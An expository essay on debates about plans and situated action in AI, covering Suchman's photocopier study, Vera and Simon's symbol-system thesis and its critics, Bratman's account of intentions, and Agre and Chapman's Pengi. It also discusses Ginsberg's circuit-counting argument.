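The misunderstanding persisted. After copying more of the document, the pair guessed that the machine would produce the other four copies by itself, and they waited eleven seconds. When nothing happened, they decided they probably had to go through the procedure five times. They only needed to lower the feeder, which was the last instruction on the screen. Suchman thinks they took this step for tidying up, like putting away the bowls after baking a cake. Later on the same tape they are using the feeder, so they did eventually reach the second stage.

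Some of this trouble had more to do with the instructions than with sensors. The opening screens explained that the user would first make an unbound copy, but the screen the pair were studying stated only that the copier had copied the page on the glass. A line saying that one copy of each page was enough for now might have prevented the false alarm. Suchman could reply that the designer had already explained this and the users had missed it. A person helping them would have heard the remark about five copies and explained again.

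### The garden path

In a garden path, the user makes a mistake that neither the user nor the program notices at the time. Another pair of users wanted four one-sided copies of an unbound three-page document. With older copiers, people had placed pages on the glass one at a time. This copier's feeder needed all the pages at once. The first instruction included this requirement, but Suchman found no sign that the users had read it. The table condenses her transcript, with each row running from left to right.

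| What the copier could not detect | What it could detect | What the screen showed next | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has two more pages to copy | A page goes into the feeder | Press Start to produce four copies | The originals are loaded |
| She looks for a Start button on the machine, and her partner points to the screen | She presses Start | The copies have been made; remove the originals | The job is complete |
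| She says, "So it made four of the first?", checks the screen and says, "Okay" | She takes out the first page | Remove the copies from the tray | Only the copies remain |
| She holds the second page over the feeder and asks whether the screen says to put it in yet | She puts in the second page | Remove the originals | There is still a page in the feeder |
| She says that she has moved the original and put in the second page | Nothing | No change | No change |

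The user's question about "four of the first" would have alerted anyone who knew the copier, because it implied that there were other pages. But the program never received the question. It treated whatever was in the feeder as "the originals," and its message that the copies had been made was consistent with her mistake.

By the end, the user was ready for the machine to copy page two, but the program required an empty feeder before it would finish the first job. She thought the instruction to remove the originals meant that she should move page one out of the way for page two, so she saw no conflict with what she was doing. A user may not discover this kind of mistake until several steps later, when it is much harder to trace.

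### Could the designer have added a test?

In a footnote, Suchman granted that a test for this case was easy to imagine, requiring more than one sheet in the feeder, but said it would not alter her basic point. Observers learn what users intend from what the users say, and a test is a substitute for hearing it. Some versions of the problem would also be easier to test for than others.

The test she imagined would have to allow for people who have only one page. But the opening form already had a field for the approximate number of images. If this user entered three, the program could have compared that number with the number of sheets in the feeder. The sensors also detected one page leaving the feeder and another going in before anyone removed the copies. A program that recorded these events could have prompted her to say whether she was copying another page of the same document.

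This program checked only the copier's current state and kept no history of how it got there. This was a design choice that the planning model does not require. PLANEX worked from a similar check, but a program can infer a plan from a series of actions. A designer could also have stored the old page-at-a-time routine as a second plan for the program to recognise.

Suchman's reply is stronger on the question of how many such tests a designer would need. Each test handles a misunderstanding that somebody has foreseen, and users will produce others. In this case the designer had foreseen the mistake and written an instruction against it, but the users passed over the instruction. People in conversation can usually correct misunderstandings without having listed them in advance.

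But her reply does not show that a machine with richer sensing would fail. She worked out what the users meant from a recording, so a camera and a microphone had captured enough evidence for someone who knew the copier and understood English. The help system had neither that evidence nor the ability to interpret it, whereas many current systems take in speech and images. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a program is likely to misread people if it matches a few detectable effects of their actions to a stored plan.

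### The plans users brought with them

The help system's plan came from its designer, so its failure to describe what users were doing does not mean that the users had no plans. The user who loaded one page at a time seems to have had a clear plan, which she had learned from other copiers, and she was ready with page two before any instruction mentioned it. The transcript fits two accounts of what she did. A defender of the planning model could say that she was executing her plan and the program had attributed the wrong plan to her, while Suchman would say that she drew on her past experience to make sense of each new screen.

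The false alarm even resembles the feedback loop that Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed. The users compared the single sheet in the tray with the five copies they wanted, found a difference and looked for a way to remove it. Suchman herself wrote that people judge how an action is going by the outcome they expect from it. She also gave the participants their tasks, so the study could not test her claim that people often discover their goals while acting.

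The tapes support her view that people must interpret instructions in the situation at hand. One pair read an instruction to pull a latch to reach the glass. They tried pushing the latch down and were startled when the whole unit began to open. "This is what you do," said one of them, who had found out what the instruction meant by carrying it out. Another user struggled to lift the latch "up and to the left" until she looked at the picture and realised that she had to lift the entire feeder.

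They also give good evidence that observers supply some of the purposes they see. Users stuck in the loop between opening and closing the feeder looked for the machine's reason for repeating itself, and one decided it had noticed that her document was in the wrong position on the glass, which it had no means of detecting. Earlier in the same session, one of the pair had read that they would need the Bound Document Aid, the name on the latch that released the feeder, and had begun to ask where it was. The copier had just finished setting its control panel, so the screen changed at that moment to a picture of it, and the program seemed to have answered her.

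## Two replies to Suchman: symbol processing and plans as commitments

Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver had helped establish the planning model, answered Suchman and several other critics in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993). He and Vera argued that situated action posed no threat to the theory behind such programs, because every program offered as an example of it already fitted the theory. *Cognitive Science* published the article with replies from Suchman, Agre, the computer scientist William Clancey, and the psychologists James Greeno and Joyce Moore.

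The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers a different reply, though it appeared the same year as Suchman's book and was not a response to it. Bratman explained how a plan can leave most things open and still constrain what a person does. Suchman's choice between plans as programs and plans as resources makes this hard to see.

### Physical symbol systems

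Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 that anything intelligent is a physical symbol system. Vera and Simon define such a system as having a memory that stores symbols and structures built from them. It also has processes that turn sensory stimuli into symbols, change the symbols in memory, and turn some of them into movements.

A symbol is a pattern that denotes something and that the system can compare with other patterns. A pattern denotes a thing if the system can use the pattern to access that thing, and so act on it or be affected by it. Seeing a cat may create a pattern in memory that denotes the cat, and another pattern may denote petting it.

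On this definition, symbols need not be words, and a person need not be aware of them. Vera and Simon describe a driver who follows a bend using the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". Psychologists call a rule of this form a production. The driver's brain does a great deal of work to recognise a bend from the light on the retina, and more to turn the wheel, but the driver notices only the road. Some critics had concluded from such cases that skilled people deal with their surroundings directly, without internal representations. Vera and Simon replied that awareness has nothing to do with whether a process uses symbols. They were right, though answering this objection does not show that people use symbols.

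Vera and Simon also wrote that people often act without planning, and the driver's rule is an example. This concedes a good deal to Suchman, who had attacked the planning model. They defended a broader theory in which planning is one of the things a symbol system may do.

### Solving a puzzle without a plan

Their neatest demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. With three disks, one method is to move the top two to peg B, the largest to C, and then the other two onto it. Moving two disks is a smaller version of the same problem, so the solver can split it up the same way. A program using this method keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory and can output its moves without checking the pegs.

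Another method doesn't use the list. Before each move, the program looks for the largest disk not yet on C. If nothing blocks that disk, the program moves it there. Otherwise it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that aside, and so on until it reaches a disk that is free to move. It moves that disk, then looks at the pegs afresh. With three disks, it works as follows.

| Move | Largest disk not yet on C | Largest disk in its way | What the program does |
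|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Medium, which has the small disk on top | Small disk to C |
| 2 | Large | Medium | Medium disk to B |
| 3 | Large | Small, now on C | Small disk to B |
| 4 | Large | None | Large disk to C |
| 5 | Medium | Small | Small disk to A |
| 6 | Medium | None | Medium disk to C |
| 7 | Small | None | Small disk to C |

Suppose that after the third move a bystander puts the small disk back on C. A solver working from its list of goals would put the large disk on top of it and break the rules. The program that looks at the pegs finds the small disk in the way and moves it to B again. It stores one goal at a time and no sequence of steps, so it follows a policy and has no plan. It is also an ordinary symbolic program, and Vera and Simon had shown that processing symbols is compatible with acting without a plan.

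People solve the puzzle in both ways. Beginners often use a version of the method that relies on looking, and with practice they tend to move towards the one that relies on stored goals. Many also number the disks and learn the rhythm in which to move them (1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4). Practice makes people plan more in this puzzle, but the example of the blind man who stops noticing his cane suggests the opposite, so neither case can serve as a general account of skill.

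### Fires, roads and coffee

Critics doubted that symbol systems could keep up with a world that changes while they plan. Vera and Simon answered with working systems, including Phoenix, a program by Paul Cohen and colleagues in which simulated bulldozers fight forest fires in a simulated Yellowstone National Park. Each bulldozer has reflexes that move it away from approaching flames within seconds. A separate planning component works over hours. If the plan requires two bulldozers to meet and one of them flees a fire, the planner detects this at its next routine check and adjusts the plan or switches to another. Cohen's team separated planning from reflexes because they doubted that reflexes alone could get several machines to meet.

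Navlab, a real vehicle, drove itself around a half-mile suburban course with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles per hour, and later exceeded 40 on a public highway. In one version, a neural network trained on video of the road and a human driver's actions did the steering. The network could follow a road but could not determine when to turn left to reach a destination, so a module with a map took over at those points.

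Both systems combined planning with quick reactions in conditions that changed while they worked, which refutes the idea that a system has to choose between the two. They are less help in deciding whether the part that reacts quickly uses symbols. Vera and Simon say in a footnote that they believe Navlab's network does, but they leave out the argument. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected that the network was plainly a different kind of mechanism from the ones Newell and Simon had described in their work on problem solving.

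Jill Larkin's program DiBS came closer to everyday life. It solved equations, did the Tower of Hanoi and worked out how to brew coffee, mostly by letting the objects in view prompt the next step. Larkin also recorded 100 errors that people made while making coffee. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something the person needed to know, such as whether the pot was already full. This is good evidence that people leave information in their surroundings instead of carrying it in their heads, as researchers on situated action had claimed, but Larkin modelled this behaviour with productions and a working memory.

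Vera and Simon then discussed their opponents' programs. Rodney Brooks's mobile robots had no central model of the world, but they converted sonar readings into numbers, added these up and turned away from nearby objects. Agre and Chapman's Pengi, which played a video game without making plans, had internal markers for things like the bee that was chasing it. Vera and Simon counted both the numbers and the markers as symbols. "The bee that is chasing me" can refer to different bees at different moments, just as "the largest disk not yet on C", which their own program used, can refer to different disks.

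### Plans as strategies

Vera and Simon also objected to Suchman's canoeing example. She had written that once the canoe is in the rapids, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. They thought this would astonish people who do dangerous work, and reported that stunt performers often put 99 per cent of their work into planning. They argued that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan should stay out of the water. In their view, the plan is an approximate route that avoids the obvious obstacles. The canoeist leaves it to dodge a rock and then returns to it, and a good plan makes such emergencies rare.

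This describes the plan's purpose better than Suchman's word "abandon" does. But Vera and Simon first exaggerated her position by writing that, on her view, the plan would serve no purpose in the rapids. They admitted in a footnote that on the same page she said its purpose was to put the canoeist in a good position. They called her discussion contradictory, but she could consistently hold that a plan determines where the canoeist starts while the strokes depend on skill.

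Vera and Simon also complained that Suchman took plans to be fixed sequences of actions. They thought most plans are strategies, which determine each action from current information about the situation. A chess master looks many moves ahead to choose one, then analyses the position again after the opponent replies. A strategy in this sense is a policy, or part of one. Vera and Simon were entitled to use "plan" this broadly, but the planning model loses much of its content if any rule for responding to circumstances counts as a plan. Pengi, which its makers built to show that activity does not require plans, would then contain many of them.

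### The answers

Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, and the first chapter of her second edition reuses material from the exchange. There she treats planning as itself a situated activity, and argues that the relation between a plan and the actions it projects is what needs explaining. The example of the stunt performers is consistent with this position. It shows that people who prepare carefully do better, but Suchman was asking how preparation in one place affects action in another.

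Agre objected to the word "symbol". LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations* quotes his complaint that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". He thought Vera and Simon were relying on a broad outlook and claiming victory for it whenever they redescribed someone else's findings in its terms.

Clancey gave the fullest answer to Vera and Simon. He distinguished symbols that an agent reads, such as the words of a recipe or the lines on a map, from symbols that a scientist attributes to the agent's internal workings. Vera and Simon had said that DNA represents information symbolically. A biologist can read DNA as a code, but the animal that carries it does not read or interpret it. Clancey accused them of treating patterns in the brain as if they were symbols that the brain reads.

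Clancey applied the same distinction to plans. A person can reread a written plan and decide that it means something different today, because people interpret what they read. He illustrated this with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. Its rules considered whether a patient had lowered resistance, and its developers could add a rule that pregnant women have lowered resistance. But the doctor answering its questions still had to judge whether a woman who had missed a period was pregnant. The program matched strings of characters, and the doctor interpreted them for the particular patient.

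Clancey thought that when people tell themselves what they are going to do next, they change how they see and act afterwards. He denied only that this works by storing an instruction in memory for another part of the brain to retrieve and carry out. He instead proposed a theory based on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's work, in which perception and movement continuously shape each other and the brain assembles each response anew. He called this a highly simplified set of hypotheses, and he had not yet worked out the mechanism in detail, whereas Vera and Simon already had working programs.

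Greeno's example was a dieter who needed three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. The dieter measured out half a cup, spread it in a circle and cut away a quarter, instead of multiplying the fractions. Greeno took this to show that people use their surroundings rather than symbolic computation. Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, pointed out that the example doesn't show this, since the brain may use symbols to guide the knife even if the dieter does no conscious arithmetic. He read Greeno and Moore's answer in the 1993 exchange more sympathetically. On his reading, they objected to modelling mental representations on words and diagrams, which someone has to look at and understand, but did not deny that people have mental representations.

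In a rejoinder to their critics, Vera and Simon answered Clancey by distinguishing five categories of symbol and denying that they had confused them, but they still defined a symbol as a pattern that denotes something. They complained that his assertions had almost no empirical support and advised cognitive psychologists to "get out of the armchair". Slezak thought that this missed the point. Clancey's charge was that they gave symbols in the brain the special properties of symbols on paper, and listing the categories separately does not answer it. Experiments could not settle the matter either, as long as both sides could describe the same results in their own terms. It is also an old philosophical problem how a pattern in the head comes to be about a cat, and Vera and Simon assumed in their definition that it had an answer.

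### Could the thesis have failed?

Vera and Simon concluded that being a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for intelligent behavior. This is a discovery only if some possible system behaves intelligently without symbols. But they were willing to count the firing of a single neuron as a symbol, provided something in the world triggered it. Any creature that responds to its surroundings has internal states of this kind. Clancey remarked that the term now covered vending machines, cats and people, and so could not help anyone design a better robot.

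Vera and Simon's formal definition of a symbol system is stricter than the way they applied it. It requires a memory that retains symbols and builds structures out of them. A thermostat with a metal strip that bends in the heat has a state that denotes the temperature, but it fails the definition because it has no such memory. Brooks's robots may fail for the same reason. Vera and Simon report that the robots discarded information after using it, yet they called the robots very good examples of orthodox symbol systems. They based that judgement on denotation alone.

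Other writers in the symbolic tradition used narrower definitions. According to LibreTexts, Andrew Wells argued in 1996 that a physical symbol system must be capable of universal computation, meaning that with the right program it could compute anything any computer can. Newell and Simon had included this requirement in 1976. Brooks's robots do not meet it, so under that definition a sufficiently clever robot of their type would refute the thesis. Vera and Simon could then have argued that the robots were not very intelligent, and they did say that the approach might suit insects better than higher-level problem solving. That is a substantial claim about what such designs can do, and more interesting than the claim that they contained symbols all along.

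The term "situated" had a similar problem. Clancey insisted that it describes how brains always work, so people are situated whichever method they use to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and also when they are asleep and dreaming. If everything a person does is situated, calling an action situated does not distinguish it from any other.

The two sides were also explaining different things. Vera and Simon wanted a mechanism that would produce the next move from what the solver can see and remember. Suchman wanted to know how people make sense of one another and of instructions. A programmer gives a Tower of Hanoi program its goal, rules and categories of disk, but Clancey thought the interesting part came earlier, when a person first notices a problem and finds words for it. The exchange therefore barely affected Suchman's claim about plans. Even if Vera and Simon were right about symbols, people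 would still often act without plans and have to interpret the plans they have.

### Bratman on what plans are for

Neither side in that exchange clearly explained why someone who can respond to circumstances should decide anything in advance. Bratman argued that people plan because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. If they left every decision to the last moment, they would often have to decide in a hurry, and nobody could rely on what they were going to do.

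Many philosophers had explained action by desires and beliefs alone. On this view, a person goes to the kitchen because they want coffee and believe there is some there. Bratman thought that this omitted intention, which differs from desire because it settles what to do. Someone may want both to play basketball this afternoon and to take a nap, and the two desires compete. Once they intend to play, they normally stop weighing the alternatives and start getting ready.

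Bratman saw plans as intentions on a larger scale and distinguished them from recipes. A cook may know every step of roasting a leg of lamb without intending to roast one. To have a plan in Bratman's sense, a person must be committed to carrying it out.

Suppose a teacher in Boston decides on Monday to fly to Chicago on Friday morning for her sister's wedding. She books a seat she can cancel for free.

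Her plan is partial. She has not decided how to get to the airport or what to wear, and it would be a waste of time to think about Friday's traffic on Monday. But the plan gives her problems to solve, such as choosing a way to reach the airport early enough for it to work. If she still has no idea on Friday morning how she will get there, her planning has gone wrong, even if she wants to be at the wedding as much as ever.

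Bratman described plans as a filter that removes incompatible options before a person weighs them. When a colleague suggests on Tuesday that they have lunch in Boston on Friday, the teacher rules it out because she will be in Chicago, without comparing the pleasures of lunch with those of the wedding.

On Wednesday she notices a Thursday evening flight with a slightly better seat. She could switch for free, but she has already chosen a flight and doesn't reconsider for so small a gain. This is what Bratman meant by saying that plans resist reconsideration. If the airline cancels her flight on Thursday, she reconsiders only the flight. She still intends to attend the wedding, so she looks for a new flight that will get her there in time.

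Suppose that she can choose from four flights, three ways of getting to the airport and five hotels. To find the best combination, she would have to compare 60 trips. If she chooses the flight first, then the hotel, then the ride, and does not go back, she considers only 12 options. She may miss the best trip, for instance because the only hotel near the wedding has no rooms on the night she arrives, but that risk is usually worth taking for a person with other things to do.

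An intention rules out options that conflict with it and prompts a search for means. A belief can also rule out options, but it doesn't prompt that search. If the teacher merely expected to be in Chicago on Friday, because she foresaw that bad weather would strand her there, she would still turn down the lunch, but she would not look for ways to make sure that she got stranded.

### Where Bratman and Suchman part

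Bratman agreed with Suchman that people's plans are mostly sketches, which they fill in later using knowledge they did not have when planning, and that this incompleteness is useful. He would have accepted her example of the canoeist.

They differ over what the plan does in the meantime. Suchman called it a resource, and a person can leave a resource unused without making a mistake. But the teacher makes a mistake if she accepts lunch in Boston while still intending to be in Chicago. Her plan is not a program either, since it does not determine every movement, but it constrains her by fixing which questions remain open. Suchman's arguments about vagueness do not count against this kind of control, because a plan can leave open how she gets to the airport and still definitely rule out lunch in Boston.

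A supporter of Suchman could answer that the teacher has to work out what conflicts with what, since the lunch could perhaps be a video call from the departure lounge. That is true, so applying the filter takes improvised judgement. But the constraint remains, because once she has judged that two things conflict, she must give up one of them.

Suchman's account also rests on watching people at work, while Bratman's rests on reasoning about what it would be sensible for creatures with limited time to do, using examples most readers will recognise. His account predicts that people will feel they should fix a double booking. It does not show how often they consult their plans, and it explains little of what happens between one pen stroke or paddle stroke and the next.

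### Software with intentions

In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack published a software design based on his ideas, in which an agent's existing plans screen out incompatible options before the agent deliberates. They added an override so that a serious enough problem or a good enough opportunity could get past the screen.

Programs along these lines became known as belief-desire-intention systems. An early one, the Procedural Reasoning System, came from SRI International, where Shakey had been built. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky gave it a store of beliefs, a set of goals, and a library of procedures written in advance. When something happened, the system picked a suitable procedure and adopted it as an intention. A step in the procedure could itself be a goal, and the system chose how to achieve it only when it reached that step. It could therefore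 respond to events halfway through a task, and its plans were partial in the way Bratman described.

Researchers could use such programs to test how readily an agent should reconsider its plans. David Kinny and Georgeff did this in 1991 in a simulated grid where targets appeared and vanished. A "bold" agent finished each plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering unnecessarily, but they did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for targets that had gone. How often an agent should reconsider therefore depends on how fast the world changes and how long reconsidering takes.

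### When holding to a plan is dangerous

That result supports an objection based on skilled action under risk. The teacher's week moves slowly and leaves time to correct mistakes, but conditions in a burning building can change in seconds. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the fire was in the basement below.

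An intention that resisted reconsideration would have killed them. Such experts also undermine one of Bratman's reasons for keeping intentions stable, that rethinking takes time. Klein found that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a type of situation and knew what to do, so changing their minds could take them almost no time. The same may be true of Vera and Simon's canoeist. After dodging a rock, a good paddler might see a better line down the right-hand side, and it would be foolish to struggle back to the left because of a decision made on the bank.

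Bratman had allowed for part of this. He thought that reasonable people have habits about when to reconsider their plans, and that a habit should be judged by how well it serves them over time. The lieutenant's habit of stopping when a fire behaves oddly passes that test. The lieutenant also kept his broader intentions, to protect his crew and deal with the fire, and changed only the means. But if skilled people revise their means whenever they notice something new, then mainly the upper levels of a plan are stable. The examples that make stability look like a general feature of intention come from calendars and travel.

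Yet danger can also be a reason to keep to a plan. Mountaineers often set a time at which they will turn back, wherever they are. A climber who reaches that time with the summit in view will be tired and short of oxygen, and will find persuasive reasons to go on. Climbers set the time beforehand because they expect their judgment to be worse during the climb.

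## Pengi and the dispute over programs that act without plans

Suchman did not propose a mechanism for deciding what a plan leaves open. Philip Agre and David Chapman, doctoral students at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tried to build one. She had introduced them to ethnomethodology, and they shared her view of plans as resources. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game and produces "complex, apparently planful activity" without an explicit model of its world. Critics doubted that the design could handle much harder tasks, because a machine that stores its responses instead of working them out might have to be impossibly large.

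### Four objections to plans as programs

In the systems Agre and Chapman criticised, a planner writes the plan and a separate component, the executive, carries it out. They described the planner as smart and the executive as dumb. The executive checks only the conditions the planner specified, and returns control to the planner when something goes wrong. Agre and Chapman raised four objections to this arrangement.

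Making a plan that is guaranteed to work takes too much computation. It amounts to writing a computer program automatically, which Chapman had proved is intractable in important cases. The difficulty grows quickly as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.

Such plans are also brittle when the world changes. Suppose someone is going to the kitchen to fetch a pen, but the door is shut or there is a pen on a desk just outside. An executive can detect the shut door by checking whether the next step is possible, but nothing prompts it to check the desk. Some bad actions, such as putting on trousers over shoes, don't violate any condition. To detect everything that should change the plan, the executive would need as much knowledge as the planner. Agre and Chapman compared systems that replan only after a failure to a driver who waits to hit something before changing direction. The comparison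 is a little unfair to PLANEX, which skipped steps that somebody else had already done, but PLANEX would not have detected the pen either.

A dumb executive needs impractically detailed instructions. The usual remedy was a library of subplans, each guaranteed to produce a certain result, so that the planner could ignore how each subplan worked. Agre and Chapman doubted that anyone could write subplans that reliably produce their results in all circumstances.

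Finally, a plan doesn't specify how to identify the objects it names. To carry out the instruction PUT-ON(A,B), which means putting one block on another, a robot has to find out which blocks are A and B. This can be hard when objects don't carry something like a bar code. People at an airport, for example, often have to work to tell their own suitcase from similar ones, and they may use any knowledge they have to do it. Any program that acts on particular objects has this problem, whether or not it uses plans, and Pengi's designers had to solve it too.

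### Directions to the subway

Agre and Chapman proposed treating a plan as a communication, like directions from a friend. They tested this on the roughly three-block walk from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. Three people who did not know the area found the station easily from one sentence of directions. The table shows how much they had to work out for themselves.

| Direction | What the walker had to supply |
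|---|---|
| Go left out of the door | "The door" is the front door of the building, and the walker should keep going in that direction |
| Go down to the end of the street | "Down" does not mean downhill, and it may be sensible to avoid slush or garbage on the way |
| Cross straight over Essex | This is Essex Street, though there is no sign near the corner |
| Go left up the hill | The hill is on another street, which the walker reaches by going briefly right, around a fence |
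| Take the first right | A driveway and the entrance to a parking lot do not count |

The walkers relied heavily on their surroundings to interpret the directions. "The hill" was clear because only one hill was visible from that corner. The missing street sign bothered all three walkers, but they went the right way.

Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games in pairs. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. The player might not have reached a doorway yet, or might need to shoot a monster on the right first. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. Where the only way out was to the right, a player might turn right without comment, realising that the partner had mixed up left and right. Most viewers would agree that these players had followed the instruction, whereas an executive that carried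 it out literally would often have walked into a wall.

A defender of planning could say that the walkers received a sketch and filled it in with their own detailed subplans. Observing three people on one route cannot rule this out. But the walkers would still have depended mostly on their ability to supply the details, and Agre and Chapman thought they had to explain that ability before they could explain the use of plans. They also hypothesized that people learn to plan by first learning to talk with others about a shared activity, so that following one's own plan is much like following somebody else's.

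### A penguin, some bees and a circuit

In the video game Pengo, bees chase a penguin around a board scattered with ice cubes. Agre (1988) gives the rules in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube at it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube at it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line. The bees tend to move towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds. A player who plans to go behind a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee will usually find that the bee has left or that another bee has kicked the cube away.

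Pengi chooses the penguin's moves with a circuit of several hundred logic gates. The circuit has no memory in which to store a plan or a map of the board. On each clock tick, it computes which way to push the joystick and whether to kick, using a visual system's signals from that tick and the previous one.

The visual system provides about twenty operations, such as finding a bee, checking whether two things line up, and checking whether the space between them is clear. Many of them use markers, which work like fingers placed on the screen. Pengi has six, and a marker on a moving object moves with it. One stays on the penguin and another on the bee that currently matters most. Pengi keeps moving a third among other nearby bees to check whether one of them matters more.

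The circuit combines these operations into what the vision researcher Shimon Ullman called visual routines. To find out where a sliding cube will stop, for example, Pengi scans from the cube across the empty space in front of it and puts a marker on the first thing it meets. It can therefore anticipate what will happen without simulating the game in an internal model.

The circuit is simple partly because the visual system handles much of the processing. The markers are a form of memory, since their positions carry over from one moment to the next. The vision was simulated, and its operations took their answers from the game's data rather than from a picture of the screen. Pengi therefore shows that a small circuit can choose sensible moves if it has visual operations like these, but not that anyone could have built such operations.

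### The bee I am chasing

Pengi represents "the bee I am chasing", which may be a different bee a moment later. A conventional program would name the bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and track where each one was. Agre called Pengi's method deictic representation, from the Greek for pointing. It picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing.

Suppose one wire in the circuit carries the signal that the bee I am chasing is running away. The circuit can respond in the same way whichever bee it is, so it doesn't need a general rule about bees or a procedure for applying that rule to BEE-34. Agre thought people dealt with many everyday things in this way. Someone who knows what to do when the cup they are drinking from is empty can do it with any cup. Vera and Simon later counted roles such as "the bee I am chasing" as symbols, but whatever they are called, they greatly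 reduce the number of distinctions the circuit has to make.

They can also cause mistakes. Agre once used his coffee mug to hold down his newspaper in a breeze at an outdoor café. When he picked up the mug to drink, the paper began to blow away. He had not connected the mug's two roles, as the cup he was drinking from and the weight on his newspaper. A deictic scheme also has trouble following one particular bee among identical ones. Agre replied that human players find this almost impossible too.

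### Two ice cubes

The two-ice-cube trick best shows how Pengi differs from a program that follows a plan. In this trick, a bee is not in line with any ice cube, so the penguin has nothing to kick at it. But if the penguin kicks a cube on the left towards the right, the cube will slide until it hits a second cube and stops directly above the bee. The penguin can then kick it downwards.

A planner could work out these four moves in advance and give them to an executive as a list. Pengi may well make the same moves, but for different reasons.

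| Move | Why the executive makes it | Why Pengi makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the left side of the first cube | It is step 1 | No cube lines up with the bee, but this one would if it slid into the other |
| Kick it to the right | It is step 2 | The penguin is beside the cube, and the other cube is in position to stop it |
| Go to the top of the cube | It is step 3 | The cube now lines up with the bee, and the space between them is clear |
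| Kick it down | It is step 4 | The penguin is next to the cube, which still has a clear path to the bee |

The executive makes the fourth move because its program counter, which tracks its place in the list, has reached four, whereas Pengi makes it because kicking this cube now is likely to kill the bee. It doesn't matter to Pengi how the cube got there. If a bee had happened to kick it into the same place, Pengi could have started with the third move. If the target flies off after the second move, Pengi drops the attack and does whatever suits the new situation.

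Some of this advantage comes from comparing Pengi with a crude executive. PLANEX, which kept no such counter, could also have skipped the first two moves. But it could only resume its plan or request a new one, whereas Pengi also abandons a routine that is going well when a better opportunity comes up.

Agre compared Pengi's method to the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver, carried out in the world instead of in a search. Each kick removes a difference between the present situation and one in which the bee is dead. Someone might make an omelette similarly, by repeatedly looking for something that needs doing and doing it. The main drawback is that some actions in the world, such as breaking eggs, cannot be undone, whereas a program searching in its model can go back and try another branch.

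### Goals without plans

Agre and Chapman say that Pengi's activity is directed towards goals, including killing certain bees, avoiding others and winning the game. Pengi does have goals in the same sense as the gun-aiming servomechanism did, because the penguin goes after bees from many different positions. Pengi is therefore strong evidence that an agent can have goals without executing a plan. It does not support the idea that goals arise only during action, because its designers built the goals into the circuit before the first game.

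They also built in much of the foresight by studying the game, identifying common patterns of play and designing the circuit to produce them. One could therefore call the circuit a plan made in advance. Agre answered that this would use the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". The circuit is better called a policy, but the objection is right that the intelligence came from the designers. If the bees changed their habits substantially, Pengi could not work out the new distinctions it would need, and its designers would have to rewire it.

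Agre reported that Pengi played a little better than he did and won from time to time, though Chapman was far better than either. Pengi combined its routines in useful ways that the two men had not foreseen, and it did silly things in situations they hadn't yet wired it for. When the game became hectic, it could be so busy with one bee that another crept up behind the penguin, which was also how Agre often lost.

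Agre and Chapman wrote that many other activities need plans, and that a harder version of Pengo might have required Pengi to consult one, perhaps for advice about which bees to attack and when. Pengi can always see the whole board, so it never has to remember what is out of sight. Agre warned that its success proved nothing about making breakfast. At the same laboratory, Rodney Brooks was building robots without central plans that faced some of the difficulties a video game leaves out.

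### Counting situations

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed having a planning program write the responses so that people didn't have to wire them by hand. Given a goal and descriptions of the available actions, the program specified a reaction for each situation that might arise. The robot would then look at its situation and do what this universal plan prescribed, which makes the plan a policy too, despite its name. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks near a baby who sometimes knocked them over or moved them.

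Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied in 1989 that a table with a line for each situation would usually be too big to build. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each with a yes-or-no reading, and any combination of readings can occur. There are then 2^n situations. Three sensors give 8 situations, 20 give 1,048,576, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90.

A circuit can be much smaller than a table. If a robot should stop whenever its bumper is pressed and otherwise keep going, one wire from the bumper is enough, however many other sensors the robot has. Ginsberg therefore asked how large a circuit one should expect to need, and compared the number of possible policies with the number of circuits that could implement them.

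The simplest decision is whether to act or not. Each of the 2^n situations has two possible answers, so there are 2^(2^n) policies. A logic gate has two inputs and one output, which allows 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any other gate. With g gates, there are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits. If this number is smaller than the number of policies, some policies have no circuit of that size.

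With 20 sensors, the two numbers are equal at about 31,000 gates, and most policies need roughly that many. Each further sensor nearly doubles the requirement, and with 300 sensors it exceeds 10^87 gates. Ginsberg gave the growth as 2^n, which is slightly too high, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

The calculation applies to policies chosen at random. Ginsberg knew that useful policies might be unusually compact, but he thought that anyone who relied on this had to defend it. Nine blocks that spell "fruitcake" can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on STRIPS, had produced a universal plan for spelling the word, but only by giving the robot sensors that computed most of the solution, reporting how much of the word was finished and which block to move next.

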